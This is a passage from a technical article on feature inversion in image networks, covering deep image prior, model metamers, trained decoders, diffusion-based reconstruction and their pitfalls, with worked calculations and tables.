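d(x, x₀) = ||Ψ(x) − Ψ(x₀)||².

But the scoring network discards some information too. If Ψ were the studied network itself, at the same layer, d would be identical to the feature loss. Every image in the pre-image would then get a perfect score, including those that look like noise to people, so the measure could never detect anything the network had lost. For example, the brightness encoder would give a perfect score to a green picture of a red apple.

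Researchers normally use a different network for scoring, but the problem remains to the extent that both networks are insensitive to the same things. SqueezeNet and VGG, the scoring networks in the ResNet-50 comparisons, learned from the same ImageNet labels as the supervised network under study. They might therefore fail to detect what that network omits, which would inflate its score. The supervised network scored best in Ericsson and colleagues' study, but MoCo beat it in Zhao and colleagues', so shared labels alone don't determine the result.

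The best protection is to use several measures with different weaknesses. *Readout Representation* checked its VGG-19 results with four more measures, and all four showed the same trends. LPIPS and DISTS compare network features, and DISTS uses VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19. PSNR and structural similarity (which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows) don't use a network, so their agreement is more reassuring because it can't come from weaknesses shared with VGG.

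Human judgement avoids this circularity, but people may rate a picture highly for looking natural when it isn't faithful. Dosovitskiy and Brox describe how this can happen in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016). When they added only a reward for realism to a decoder's pixel error, its blurry pictures became more natural but no longer showed the objects in the original, because any natural-looking image that roughly fitted the blur would score well.

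A safer way to check for such errors is to show people a reconstruction with several candidate originals and ask which one it came from. Asking which picture looks better would miss the errors. If the candidates differ in only one property, such as the hue of an apple or the direction a fox is facing, the share of correct answers measures whether that property survived. With four candidates, guessing would be right 25% of the time.

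## Why a picture and a feature vector do not match one to one

A feature vector is the features that a layer outputs for an image, written as one long list of numbers. The studied network always computes the same vector from the same image, but very different images can produce nearly identical vectors, and inversion can return nearly the same picture from a wide range of vectors.

### Recovering a photograph from damaged features

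In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani tested how much noise can be added to an image's features before the image can no longer be recovered. They computed the features of 64 ImageNet photographs at every convolutional layer of VGG-19 and added independent random noise to each feature value, at ten strengths. They then ran DIP for 10,000 iterations to find an image whose features matched the noisy ones. They counted a photograph as recovered if the correlation distance (one minus the correlation coefficient) between its pixels and those of the reconstruction was below 0.1.

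They also used correlation distance to measure the damage. If the features have variance Var(h) and the noise has variance σ², the distance between the original and damaged features is about

c = 1 − 1/√(1 + σ²/Var(h)), so σ²/Var(h) = 1/(1 − c)² − 1.

A distance of 0.7 therefore requires noise with 1/0.09 − 1 = 10.1 times the variance of the features. If a feature typically differs from the average by 1, the noise typically changes it by more than 3.

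The representation size of an image at a layer is the largest distance at which the image is still recoverable. The table gives the published averages. The counts are for a 224 by 224 image, and the last column applies the formula above to the average size. For the first row, Onoo and colleagues added noise to the pixels themselves and fitted DIP directly to the noisy image, without a studied network.

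| Features | Numbers per image | Representation size | Noise variance relative to the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 150,528 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| conv1_1 | 3,211,264 | 0.81 | 27 |
| conv2_1 | 1,605,632 | 0.78 | 20 |
| conv3_1 | 802,816 | 0.73 | 13 |
| conv4_1 | 401,408 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| conv5_1 | 100,352 | 0.11 | 0.3 |

The size varies greatly between photographs at the deeper layers. At conv5_1 the standard deviation is 0.17, larger than the average, so many photographs must have a size at or near zero. A size of zero can mean either that a little noise is enough to prevent recovery or that DIP could not recover the photograph even from undamaged features.

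### How redundancy cancels the noise

Onoo and colleagues attribute the large sizes to redundancy. They illustrate this with a simulation of 100 neurons that together encode a single number between 0 and 1, each responding most strongly to a different value. Even if noise disturbs all 100 responses, the value whose noise-free responses are closest to them is usually the right one, because the errors rarely all point towards the same wrong value.

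Conv1_1 outputs about 21 numbers for every pixel value. As a rough model, suppose these were 21 copies of the pixel value, each with its own random error. The best-fitting image would average the copies at each pixel, which divides the noise variance by 21. For recovery within 0.1, the noise variance after averaging can be at most 0.23 times the pixel variance, so the noise variance in each copy could be about five times the pixel variance. That corresponds to a representation size of 0.59, well below the measured 0.81.

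DIP can account for the rest. Adjusting pixels directly to match a noisy image would reproduce the noisy image, so the size in pixel space would be 0.1. DIP raised it to 0.32, which means it tolerated about five times as much noise. Combining this tolerance with the 21 copies predicts a size of 0.80 for conv1_1, almost exactly what Onoo and colleagues measured. The same calculation gives 0.73 for conv2_1 and 0.63 for conv3_1, both below the measured values, and 0.51 for conv4_1, which is above the measured value. The close match at conv1_1 may be partly luck, because real features are not copies of pixels and deep layers discard information.

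Onoo and colleagues correctly argue from the pixel-space result that DIP alone can't explain the sizes in the lower and middle layers, since 0.32 is far below 0.73. But if the effects of DIP and redundancy multiply, as the rough model suggests, 0.81 depends on DIP as well as VGG-19, and a better denoiser would give a larger size for the same layer. The average is only slightly above the pixel-space value at conv4_1 and is below it at conv5_1.

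The main findings held up in the runs without DIP, which is better evidence that the network contributes. But Onoo and colleagues present those runs as graphs and pictures and give no representation sizes, so it is hard to tell how much DIP adds.

Onoo and colleagues also inverted language models, where no image prior is involved. They recovered every token (word or part of a word) of a sample text from the first layer they tested in BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, at a distance of 0.4. At 0.8, 57% of the tokens were wrong. Text has the advantage that each token must come from a fixed vocabulary of 30,522, so choosing the best match removes small errors, much as rounding does. Even so, GPT-2 tolerated much less noise than BERT, and they could not explain the difference by vocabulary or layer size.

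In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) provide further support for the role of redundancy. They object that whole-image inversion mixes the effects of all the layers before the chosen one with the method's own prior, so for each convolutional layer of nine ImageNet networks, they used a linear decoder to recover small patches of that layer's own input from its output. They divided the number of independent directions in which the patches mostly vary by the number of output channels. When this ratio was below 1, the decoder recovered nearly everything, regardless of the layer's depth. Four ResNet-50 layers with identical dimensions scored between 0.38 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect recovery, because their inputs varied in different numbers of directions. The number of features is therefore only a rough guide to redundancy.

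The measured representation sizes also apply only to random noise. Representation size is defined as the largest distance in any direction, but Onoo and colleagues tested random directions, and in the 21-copy model only about 5% of random noise lies in directions that correspond to changing the picture. A change made entirely in those directions would turn the features of one photograph into those of another, and inversion would correctly return the other photograph. Many vectors within a distance of 0.81 from a fox's own vector therefore belong to other images and don't lead back to the fox.

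### The zero for noise images

Onoo and colleagues also measured representation size for four images of pure noise, with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 255. The size was zero at every layer of VGG-19. They conclude that the size depends on the kind of image and on how well the network has learned to handle it, and that it reflects the network's "perceptual reliability".

DIP could produce this result by itself. Ulyanov and colleagues found that the generator needs far more iterations to fit white noise than to fit a photograph. If it can't reproduce a noise image within 10,000 iterations, the size will be zero whatever the studied network does.

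The size of zero at conv1_1 is more plausibly a failure of the search than a property of the features. Conv1_1 has enough filters to determine the pixels, whether or not they form a photograph, so a noise image should be recoverable from its undamaged features. In the 21-copy model, such an image would also tolerate as much damage as any other when the search adjusts pixels directly. Deeper layers may well discard noise, but an experiment that already fails at the first layer can't show whether they do.

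Repeating the test on the noise images without DIP would be a useful check, since Onoo and colleagues report such runs only for the 64 photographs. A second check would be to fit the generator directly to the four noise images for 10,000 iterations. If it failed to reproduce them even then, the zeros would carry no information about VGG-19.

According to a summary of the later conference version of *Readout Representation*, the difference between natural and noise images partly remained in another control, a VGG-19 with random weights. If so, training can't be the whole cause. But unless the control also left out DIP, it would not separate the effect of VGG-19's architecture from that of the generator's.

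The same concern applies, less strongly, to a comparison of eight photographs that VGG-19 classified correctly with eight that it misclassified. The correctly classified photographs had larger representation sizes, especially in the later layers. Onoo and colleagues suggest that successful classification is associated with more redundant features. But the misclassified photographs may also be more cluttered or finely detailed, and DIP fits fine detail late. With 16 photographs, it would be easy to check whether the generator fits the two groups equally well.

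### Representation defined by recovery

Onoo and colleagues use these results to argue for an alternative to the causal definition of representation, which they trace to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and consider dominant in research on the senses. Under the causal definition, a neural state represents whatever produced it, so a feature vector produced by a photograph of a fox represents that photograph.

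They object that this view can't account for mistakes. If someone mistakes a rope for a snake, a rope caused the activity in their brain. The causal view, as Onoo and colleagues describe it, implies that the activity represents a rope, even though the person reports a snake and will act as if there were one. Dreams are a harder case, because there is nothing in front of the dreamer for the activity to represent.

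Their alternative builds on philosophical theories that define representation by the information a state carries or by its function for whatever uses it:

h represents s if and only if s = π(h).

Here h is a feature vector or brain state, s is some content, and π is the readout, any procedure that extracts content from h. In the rope example, the readout is the person's report. The state represents a snake, and it misrepresents the scene because the correct answer is a rope. The definition of misrepresentation requires the readout to be right for at least two inputs with different correct answers, which excludes a readout that outputs "snake" for every input. In the VGG-19 experiments, the readout is feature inversion, and every damaged vector from which inversion recovers the fox counts as a representation of the fox.

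This definition works well for the rope and the dream, but it makes what a vector represents depend on the readout. If DIP turns the conv1_1 features of a noise image into something smoother, those features misrepresent the noise under this definition, even if a different search would recover it exactly. By the same definition, CLIP's features would have represented a plain patch of colour when DIP returned a flat, single-colour picture from them. Onoo and colleagues correctly say that the framework works with any readout, but a claim about what features represent is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the generator, the loss and the number of iterations. The definition also treats everything that inversion can recover as represented, including information that the later layers never use.

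The experiment doesn't refute the causal view. VGG-19 still assigns exactly one vector to each image, and most of the damaged vectors are ones it would not output for any image. Someone who holds the causal view can describe them as corrupted versions of the fox's vector, just as a word with two wrong letters is still readable without being a second correct spelling. The experiment does establish that an early layer of VGG-19 specifies a photograph with a great deal of redundancy, so small errors in matching its features can hardly matter, while deep layers have much less redundancy.

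### Unrecognisable images with the right features

Many images also share one vector. Feather and colleagues call such images model metamers, after the term for physically different colours that look the same to people. The noise-like pictures they got from deep layers could have resulted from the search failing to find a match, so their precautions matter as much as the result.

Each metamer, an image made to match a photograph's features, started as noise, and its pixels were adjusted for 24,000 steps. The 400 source photographs comprised 25 from each of 16 categories. The process used no generator and, in the main experiments, no smoothing. A metamer had to pass two tests before anyone saw it. Its features had to match the photograph's more closely than expected by chance, judged on three measures against a million random pairs of training images. The network also had to assign it to the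 same category as the photograph. The correlation between the two sets of features was typically close to 1, and the small remaining differences in match did not predict which metamers people could recognise.

Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. They recognised about 89% of natural images in a laboratory pilot and did at least as well online. On metamers from the last stages of ten standard networks, they scored close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. Yet each network puts its metamers in the same categories as the photographs.

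Feather and colleagues tested several possible causes. Four self-supervised networks, including SimCLR and MoCo-v2, gave similar results, so training with labels is not the cause. Networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet did no better than ordinary ones, which makes texture bias an unlikely cause. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify images altered to fool it, made metamers much easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than photographs.

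Other networks also usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers, and the ones they did recognise tended to be those that people recognised. This suggests that each network ignores some differences that the task didn't require it to ignore. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* supports this by matching the features of several networks at once, switching between them every few iterations. The resulting images could look natural and recognisable even for late layers, because an image that matches the features of several networks can't depend on the peculiarities of any one of them.

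### Any picture with any scores

Metamers are found by searching, and no search matches features perfectly. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, avoided this problem with a network that can run backwards. It outputs as many numbers as the image contains, and no two images have the same complete output. The first 1,000 numbers are the scores for the ImageNet categories. The classifier does not use the rest, which Jacobsen and colleagues call nuisance variables.

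For example, a network could take two pixels and output their sum as its score, with their difference (left minus right) as the nuisance variable. Image A is (60, 40), with a sum of 100 and a difference of 20. Image B is (10, 70), with a sum of 80 and a difference of −60. Combining A's sum with B's difference and solving for the pixels gives (20, 80). This image has the same score as A, but it is dark on the left and bright on the right, like B.

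Jacobsen and colleagues did the same with ImageNet photographs, combining the 1,000 scores of one with the nuisance variables of another. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but had exactly the scores of the first. The researchers found they could attach almost any content to any set of scores. The network was otherwise an ordinary classifier, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7% for VGG-19. An approximate version of the experiment, using a gradient search, gave the same result for ResNet-152, which can't be run backwards.

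Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training objective, which rewards scores that predict the label. Once some features predict it well, the objective gives no further reward for using others. If fur alone separates foxes from cars in the training images, the scores need not depend on wheels, and the information about wheels stays in the nuisance variables. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the nuisance variables, while training the main network to make that impossible. This forces all the information about the label into the scores.

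These results show that an image can have the same 1,000 scores as a picture of a fox without looking at all like a fox. They concern only the final scores, where invariance is greatest, so they don't show that an image of anything can be made to match a given set of conv4 features.

### What the prior selects

Zhao and colleagues used DIP to reconstruct complete scenes from the last convolutional layer of a MoCo network. Feather and colleagues, working without a prior, generated images from the late stages of a MoCo network that people could hardly recognise. These results are compatible because both kinds of image can belong to the same pre-image. DIP returns a member that the generator can produce quickly, which tends to be recognisable, and never returns the noise-like members. Feather and colleagues make this criticism of visualisation research in general, writing that natural image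 priors "mask the extent to which" the pictures would otherwise diverge from anything meaningful to people.

We already know that a recognisable image with the right features exists, because the original photograph is one. A DIP picture is informative because the search gets close to the original without access to it. This shows that the features, together with the generator's biases, are enough to single out something like the original. It doesn't show that other images with those features look similar. A single noise image whose features closely match the photograph's is enough to prove that the network's features at that layer do not distinguish the two.

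Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, measured how much the choice of prior changes the conclusion. They altered random noise to match a photograph's features, then asked people whether the result looked more like the photograph or the original noise. Without a prior, people chose the photograph for 5.3% of the images from a standard ResNet-50 and 99.5% of those from an adversarially trained one. The 5.3% is partly due to the starting point, because any part of the noise that doesn't affect the features stays in the image. In a fairer test, people had to match each result to one of three photographs. They were right 38.4% of the time for the standard network, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, and 99.5% of the time for the adversarially trained one.

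Nanda and colleagues then changed only the prior. With a combination of rules that favour smooth, stable images, the standard network's results showed some of the photograph's colour patterns. With a rule that favoured images unlike the photograph, even the adversarially trained network yielded images that looked nothing like it. The same two networks can therefore appear to match human vision or to differ from it completely, depending on the prior. Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without any prior. In DIP studies, then, a recognisable picture is poor evidence that a network ignores the same things people do.

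A prior can also make the match worse. When Feather and colleagues added the TV prior to their search on AlexNet, people recognised more of the metamers, though still far fewer than photographs, but the features matched less well. At the first layer, with the strongest smoothing, only 2 of the 400 images passed the tests for a successful match. Some of the gain in recognition may therefore come from images that lie outside the pre-image.

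Searching without a prior doesn't give a fair sample of the pre-image either. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared metamers with images from a gradient-free search. For the late layers of standard networks, the images from this search were further from the original than the metamers, but other networks recognised them far more often. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not sample metamers evenly. Their main finding still holds, because the unrecognisable images exist however rare they are, but the sampling problem means that nobody knows what a typical member of a deep layer's pre-image looks like.

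### Whether only natural images matter

One can argue that none of this matters in practice, because networks learn from photographs and mostly process photographs, and a camera will essentially never produce the noise that Feather and colleagues found. Training leaves a network's response to other inputs largely unspecified, so strange behaviour on such inputs is unsurprising, as Feather and colleagues remark. On this view, the natural pre-image is the right one to study, and the prior should exclude the rest.

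The reply is right for the questions that most DIP studies address. Someone who wants to know whether a layer records which way a fox is facing needs to compare two possible photographs of a fox, and an image of noise with the same features doesn't help.

The reply fails for broader claims, such as the claim that a network sees as people do. Metamers are direct evidence against that claim, because people don't mistake noise for a fox. The reply also holds only if nobody constructs inputs on purpose, which an attacker would do. And adversarial training and some changes of architecture made metamers more recognisable, so poor behaviour outside the training data is not just a result of learning from photographs.

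The problem may also occur near natural images. Jacobsen and colleagues describe their combined images as "visually close to natural images", but these would be typical photographs only if the scores and the nuisance variables were independent. They can't be independent in a classifier that is right about 70% of the time, because a photograph of a car rarely has the scores of a photograph of a fox. The combined images lie somewhere between photographs and noise, and it is unknown how often a real photograph comes close to one.

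Even where the reply holds, it only justifies restricting the search to natural images. DIP instead favours smooth and repetitive images, whether or not they are natural.

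## Checking the results with trained decoders and diffusion models

DIP's bias toward smooth, repetitive images can hide information in a layer's features. Decoders and diffusion models trained on many photographs have different biases, so they are useful for checking DIP's results, especially its failures.

### What a decoder can find that DIP misses

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers for each pixel: the brightness, and one hundredth of the difference between red and blue. A reconstruction that gets the red-blue difference wrong by 100 adds only 1 to the feature loss, the same as a brightness error of 1. DIP could therefore produce an image that matches the features closely but has a badly wrong hue. A decoder can learn from many examples to multiply the second number by 100, which recovers the difference exactly.

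To find out whether features φ contain information about a property p, one tests the decoder on images that were not in its training set. Without the features, the best guess is the average value of p, and the average squared error of that guess is the variance of p. This variance splits into two parts:

Var(p) = E[Var(p | φ)] + Var(E[p | φ]).

E[Var(p | φ)] is the lowest mean squared error any decoder can reach, and Var(E[p | φ]) is the variance that the features account for. If p has a variance of 2,500 and a decoder's mean squared error on many unseen images is 1,600, the features account for at least 36% of the variance. We couldn't conclude from an error of 2,500 that the features account for none of it, because a larger decoder or longer training might lower the error.

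The average colour is often too easy a baseline. A decoder that colours lawns green from their texture will beat it even if the studied network has discarded all colour. A stricter baseline is a second decoder trained on the features of greyscale copies of the same photographs. If the ordinary decoder gets colours right more often than the greyscale one, the studied network must have preserved some colour information.

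### Comparing encoders with one decoder design

*Understanding Transformer-based Vision Models through Inversion* (Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues, 2024) extended trained decoders from convolutional networks to vision transformers. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues) used trained decoders to compare encoders, the networks that turn images into features for other systems to use.

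Their decoder first scales the feature vector at each position in the last layer's grid to length 1. Four transformer blocks combine information from different positions, and upsampling layers then enlarge the grid to the size of the image. Training minimises the squared pixel error on 115,000 COCO photographs, with another 4,000 kept for validation. Each encoder needs its own decoder, which takes 6 to 24 hours to train on three A100 graphics processors.

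The main comparison is between SigLIP and SigLIP2, two relatives of CLIP with the same architecture. SigLIP learns only to match images with captions. SigLIP2 also learns to write captions, to fill in hidden parts of images and to match the outputs of another copy of itself. Allakhverdov and colleagues scored each reconstruction by the cosine similarity between its features and those of the original image, using CLIP and a larger SigLIP2 to compute the features.

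SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions than SigLIP at all four input sizes, from 224 to 512 pixels, with both scorers. The largest of the eight p-values was about 0.0002, but a small p-value doesn't mean that the difference is large. The SigLIP2 scorer might be biased towards its own family, but the CLIP scores show the same difference. The cause is slightly uncertain because SigLIP was trained on English captions and SigLIP2 on captions in many languages.

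The team then ranked more encoders and singled out three for good reconstructions: InternViT (448-pixel images), SigLIP2 (512-pixel images), and SAM (1,024-pixel images), which was trained to outline objects. They attributed the good reconstructions to higher resolution and training on image tasks.

Resolution probably explains much of this ranking. SigLIP2, SAM and the CLIP models with 224-pixel inputs all output exactly one number per pixel value. But a 16-by-16-pixel patch covers about a twentieth as much of the scene in a 1,024-pixel image as in a 224-pixel one, so it usually contains less detail. The scoring networks also work on small images, which hides fine errors in large reconstructions. InternViT doesn't fit the explanation about image tasks well, since its training relied on captions and a language model. Its larger output, 1.7 numbers per pixel value, may have helped. The evidence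 that image tasks matter therefore comes mainly from SigLIP and SigLIP2.

### Colour changes as rotations of the features

Swapping the red and blue channels of a photograph changes its features. Allakhverdov and colleagues tested whether a single matrix Q could predict the change at every position in every image. Using 1,024 photographs and their swapped copies, they chose Q to minimise

Σ ||Qf − f*||²,

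where f and f* are the 768 numbers at one position before and after the swap. They required QᵀQ = I, which allows Q to rotate or reflect a list of numbers but not to stretch it. They also required QQ = I, because swapping the channels twice restores the photograph.

The swap turns each pixel (R, G, B) into (B, G, R). It leaves G and R + B unchanged and reverses the sign of R − B. Q likewise preserves some directions in the features and reverses others. If the swap acts this way inside the encoder, SigLIP2 stores the difference between red and blue in the reversed directions.

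On new photographs, applying Q to the features and then decoding them gave almost the same picture as decoding the features of the photograph's colour-swapped version. The decoder had learned only from normal colours and could not have guessed an orange sky, so the colour must have come from the features, as with Dosovitskiy and Brox's blue apple.

Allakhverdov and colleagues also fitted a matrix without either requirement. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches particular directions, still lay mostly near 1 and −1. This is better evidence than the original fit, because the requirements there allowed only 1 and −1.

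A matrix fitted to a 10% reduction in blue also worked as expected. Applying it twelve times should leave 28% of the blue (0.9¹²), and the decoded pictures looked much like photographs with the blue channel removed. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders*, a later version of the study, adds experiments with vision-language models, which confirmed that the colour swaps change the apparent colours of the decoded pictures.

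A matrix that turns the features of greyscale photographs into those of colour photographs worked too, at least for skin, trees, grass and sky. The greyscale photographs contain no hue, so these colours are guesses based on how such things usually look. A blue sky in a decoded picture is therefore weak evidence that an encoder retains colour.

### Decoders built for image generation

Many image generators work on a compressed version of an image and need a decoder to turn the result back into pixels. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual compression network, SD-VAE, with a frozen encoder and uses its patch features. The decoder's training loss combines absolute pixel error, a perceptual distance and an adversarial term, which rewards images that another network cannot tell from real photographs.

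The table gives their reconstruction scores and the accuracy of a simple ImageNet classifier on the same features. A lower rFID is better.

| Source of the features | rFID | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAE (masked autoencoder) | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that encoders trained to recognise content also keep fine detail, contrary to a common assumption. MAE's lead makes sense because it was trained to fill in missing pixels.

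However, rFID measures realism more than fidelity. It compares the average and covariance of a third network's features over all the reconstructions with those over all the originals, but never compares a reconstruction with its own original. A decoder that returned the right photographs in the wrong order would have a perfect rFID of 0. The pixel error in the training loss makes this very unlikely, but a decoder could still invent smaller details that rFID doesn't detect. The adversarial term encourages such inventions and removes the blur that marks uncertainty in a plain decoder's pictures.

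The score also depends on the decoder. With the same DINOv2 features, a larger decoder improved rFID from 0.58 to 0.49. Small, medium and large versions of DINOv2 scored 0.52, 0.49 and 0.52. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that even the small version preserves enough detail. It may, but a good decoder could also have replaced lost detail with something equally realistic. Scores comparing each image with its reconstruction would help settle the question.

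*RAE-AR* (2026) uses this recipe to decode DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE features for a different kind of image generator. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) improves the recipe's reconstructions by combining the encoder's last several layers. Each layer of a transformer computes its output from the previous layer's, so the last layer can't contain image detail that the earlier ones lack. The improvement therefore means that the last layer has either lost some detail or stores it in a form that is harder to decode.

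### Diffusion models conditioned on features

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In training, random noise ε is added to a photograph x, and the model learns to predict the noise from the noisy picture and the photograph's features h. Leaving out some scaling factors, it minimises

||ε̂(x + ε, h) − ε||²,

where ε̂ is the prediction. To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, using the same h throughout. Different starting noise gives a different picture.

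In the brightness example, where half the pixels with Y = 60 were red and half were green, the best decoder returned brown. A well-trained diffusion model would return red in about half of its samples and green in the rest. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) gives the usual rule for interpreting such samples, which is that the features contain what the samples have in common and not what varies between them. But as with repeated DIP runs, the samples can also agree because the model always fills in missing detail the same way, for example with a blue sky, so an unusual original image is again the better test.

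Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent introduced an early version, called RCDM, in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021). They applied it to ResNet-50s, mostly using the 2,048 numbers left after the network averages its last grid. To check the samples, they computed each sample's features and ranked 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by how similar their features were. The original photograph ranked first almost every time for DINO (average rank 1.00) and nearly as often for SimCLR (1.16). For a supervised network, the average rank was 5.65.

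Their results help explain the wrong hues in DIP pictures from contrastive networks such as SimCLR. When they converted a photograph to grey or changed its colours, the samples from DINO and SimCLR features changed accordingly, although both networks had been trained with colour augmentation. Colour information was much weaker in the output of the projector, a small network added on top of the main one during training. The training loss applies to the projector's output, so the projector can discard colour that the layers below it retain. The evidence is a few samples from altered versions of one photograph, judged by eye, but it supports the view that colour is faint in the features rather than absent.

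Bordes and colleagues also compared RCDM directly with DIP on a photograph of a dog and one of the Earth. RCDM's pictures were clearer and showed that the supervised features did not determine the background, which was hard to see with DIP. But the comparison used averaged features, which give DIP no separate target for each position, so DIP might have done better with the full grid of features.

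RCDM can fail as well. A model trained on ImageNet did poorly at reconstructing street-scene label maps, which are images made up of flat coloured regions. Bordes and colleagues then trained another RCDM on such maps but kept the same DINO encoder, trained only on ImageNet. The new model reproduced the maps almost exactly, so the features did contain the information, and the first model had failed because it had not learned to generate such images.

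In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) used the full grid instead of averaged features. They froze the weights of a small version of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and trained an additional network to steer the generator with the grid. This training took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors for each studied network. The table shows how closely the features of the resulting pictures match the target, and how often the studied network gives a picture the same top label as the original. As a baseline, the last column shows how often the studied network recognises pictures that the generator made from only a written class name and its broader category.

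| Studied network | Cosine similarity, full grid | Cosine similarity, averaged features | Same top label, full grid | Recognised, class name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 63% | 68% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 0.18 | 76% | 71% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 81% | 72% |

The label score is poor evidence of a faithful reconstruction, since a class name alone scores slightly higher for ResNet-50. The two label columns aren't perfectly comparable, because one counts the network's label for the original as correct and the other counts the class in the prompt. The cosine similarities are more informative, and they are much higher for the full grid, so the pictures reflect the grid's spatial information.

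Even so, the match is loose. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine similarity of 0.40 means the squared distance between them is 1.2 times the squared length of either one. Setting all the features to zero would give a smaller squared distance, equal to the squared length. FeatInv's pictures for ResNet-50 look natural, but most are far from the pre-image.

The pictures from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 resembled the originals even in colour and fine detail, while those from ResNet-50 had the right composition but less accurate colours and textures. Neukirch and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the features. Training must account for at least part of it, because the two newer networks were also trained on more images, and a ResNet-50 with a more recent training recipe reached a similarity of 0.50.

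### When the prior supplies the picture

Research on reconstructing what people see from brain scans shows that a strong prior can be badly misleading. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, two methods that had produced strikingly realistic pictures. Both predict features of the image and its caption from brain activity, then give these features to a diffusion model.

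Shirakawa and colleagues first tried the methods on another dataset, whose test images came from categories absent from the training set. The pictures still looked realistic but were much less accurate. The methods produced realistic scenes even when people had been looking at simple geometric shapes. An earlier method from the same laboratory, iCNN, gave faithful results on both datasets.

They then shuffled the test scans to remove any information about the images. The study that introduced StableDiffusionReconstruction had generated five pictures per image and shown the one most similar to the original. When they selected pictures in the same way, the shuffled scans also produced convincing ones.

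The original dataset made this possible. Its caption features form only about 40 clusters, such as giraffes or tennis, and many test images closely resemble training images. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed a whole cluster from the training data, the translation step often failed to place a single one of that cluster's test images correctly. Part of the reason is mathematical. A linear translation can only output weighted sums of the training features,

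ŷ = Σ mᵢyᵢ,

so it can't produce features that point in a direction missing from the training set.

A common score had hidden the problem. It measures how often a prediction is closer to the true image than to another test image. Suppose a method recovers only the category, and the test set has k equally common categories. The method is always right when the two categories differ and right half the time when they match:

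accuracy = (1 − 1/k) + 0.5/k.

This is 75% for two categories and almost 99% for 40, although the method has recovered nothing else about the image.

The most useful check for feature inversion uses no brain data. Shirakawa and colleagues gave each generator the true features of an image, as if they had been translated perfectly from brain activity. The two diffusion methods produced pictures with similar content but a different appearance, while iCNN's pictures closely resembled the originals. The diffusion methods therefore could not have reconstructed the images accurately even from perfect scans.

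A realistic appearance is weaker evidence that a picture is faithful than it used to be. Suppose 10% of a method's pictures are faithful, and all of these look realistic. If only 5% of the unfaithful pictures look realistic, a realistic picture has a 69% chance of being faithful. If a better generator makes 95% of the unfaithful pictures look realistic, that chance falls to about 10%.

The same risk applies to RCDM and FeatInv, which learned from ImageNet photographs of the same categories used in most of the tests. When Neukirch and colleagues tried FeatInv on artworks, the reconstructions still reproduced the content well, but their style differed more from the originals. Removing whole categories from the training set would be a stricter test.

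A learned prior can still reveal real information. Shirakawa and colleagues inverted VGG-19 with three priors and compared the reconstructions with three original images. They judged that direct optimisation with the TV prior recovered the images from as deep as about the 11th of 19 layers, DIP from the 13th, and a generator trained on photographs from the 15th. A failure with DIP at the 15th layer therefore would not show that the layer had lost the image information.

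### Choosing a method

The times in the table come from different studies and hardware, so they are only a rough guide.

| | TV prior | DIP | Trained decoder | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | none | none | typically 100,000 images or more | a large image set, often plus a pretrained generator |
| Time per image | about 6 seconds | several minutes | milliseconds | about 4 seconds |
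| Typical error | noise or blur | smooth or repeated texture, arbitrary hue | blur, or colours typical of the training images | realistic detail that was not in the original |
| What a success shows | the features and a smoothness rule are enough to recover the content | the features and an untrained generator are enough to recover it | the features contain the information, if the decoder beats a suitable baseline on unseen images | the same, if the samples also match an unusual original |
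| What a failure shows | little, since the rule is weak | possible loss of information, if the features match well | this decoder could not extract the information | the same, though varied samples suggest that the features leave the detail open |

DIP is still the better choice when there are too few suitable images to train a decoder, as may happen with specialised medical scans. It also needs less processor time for small studies. Training one of Allakhverdov and colleagues' decoders takes 18 to 72 hours, enough for roughly 500 to 2,000 DIP inversions at two minutes each, and each layer studied needs its own decoder.

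DIP also has an advantage when the picture must match the features, since a plain decoder isn't trained for that. It avoids one cause of failure on images unlike any available training set, such as RCDM's label maps, because it has no training set whose gaps could limit its output.
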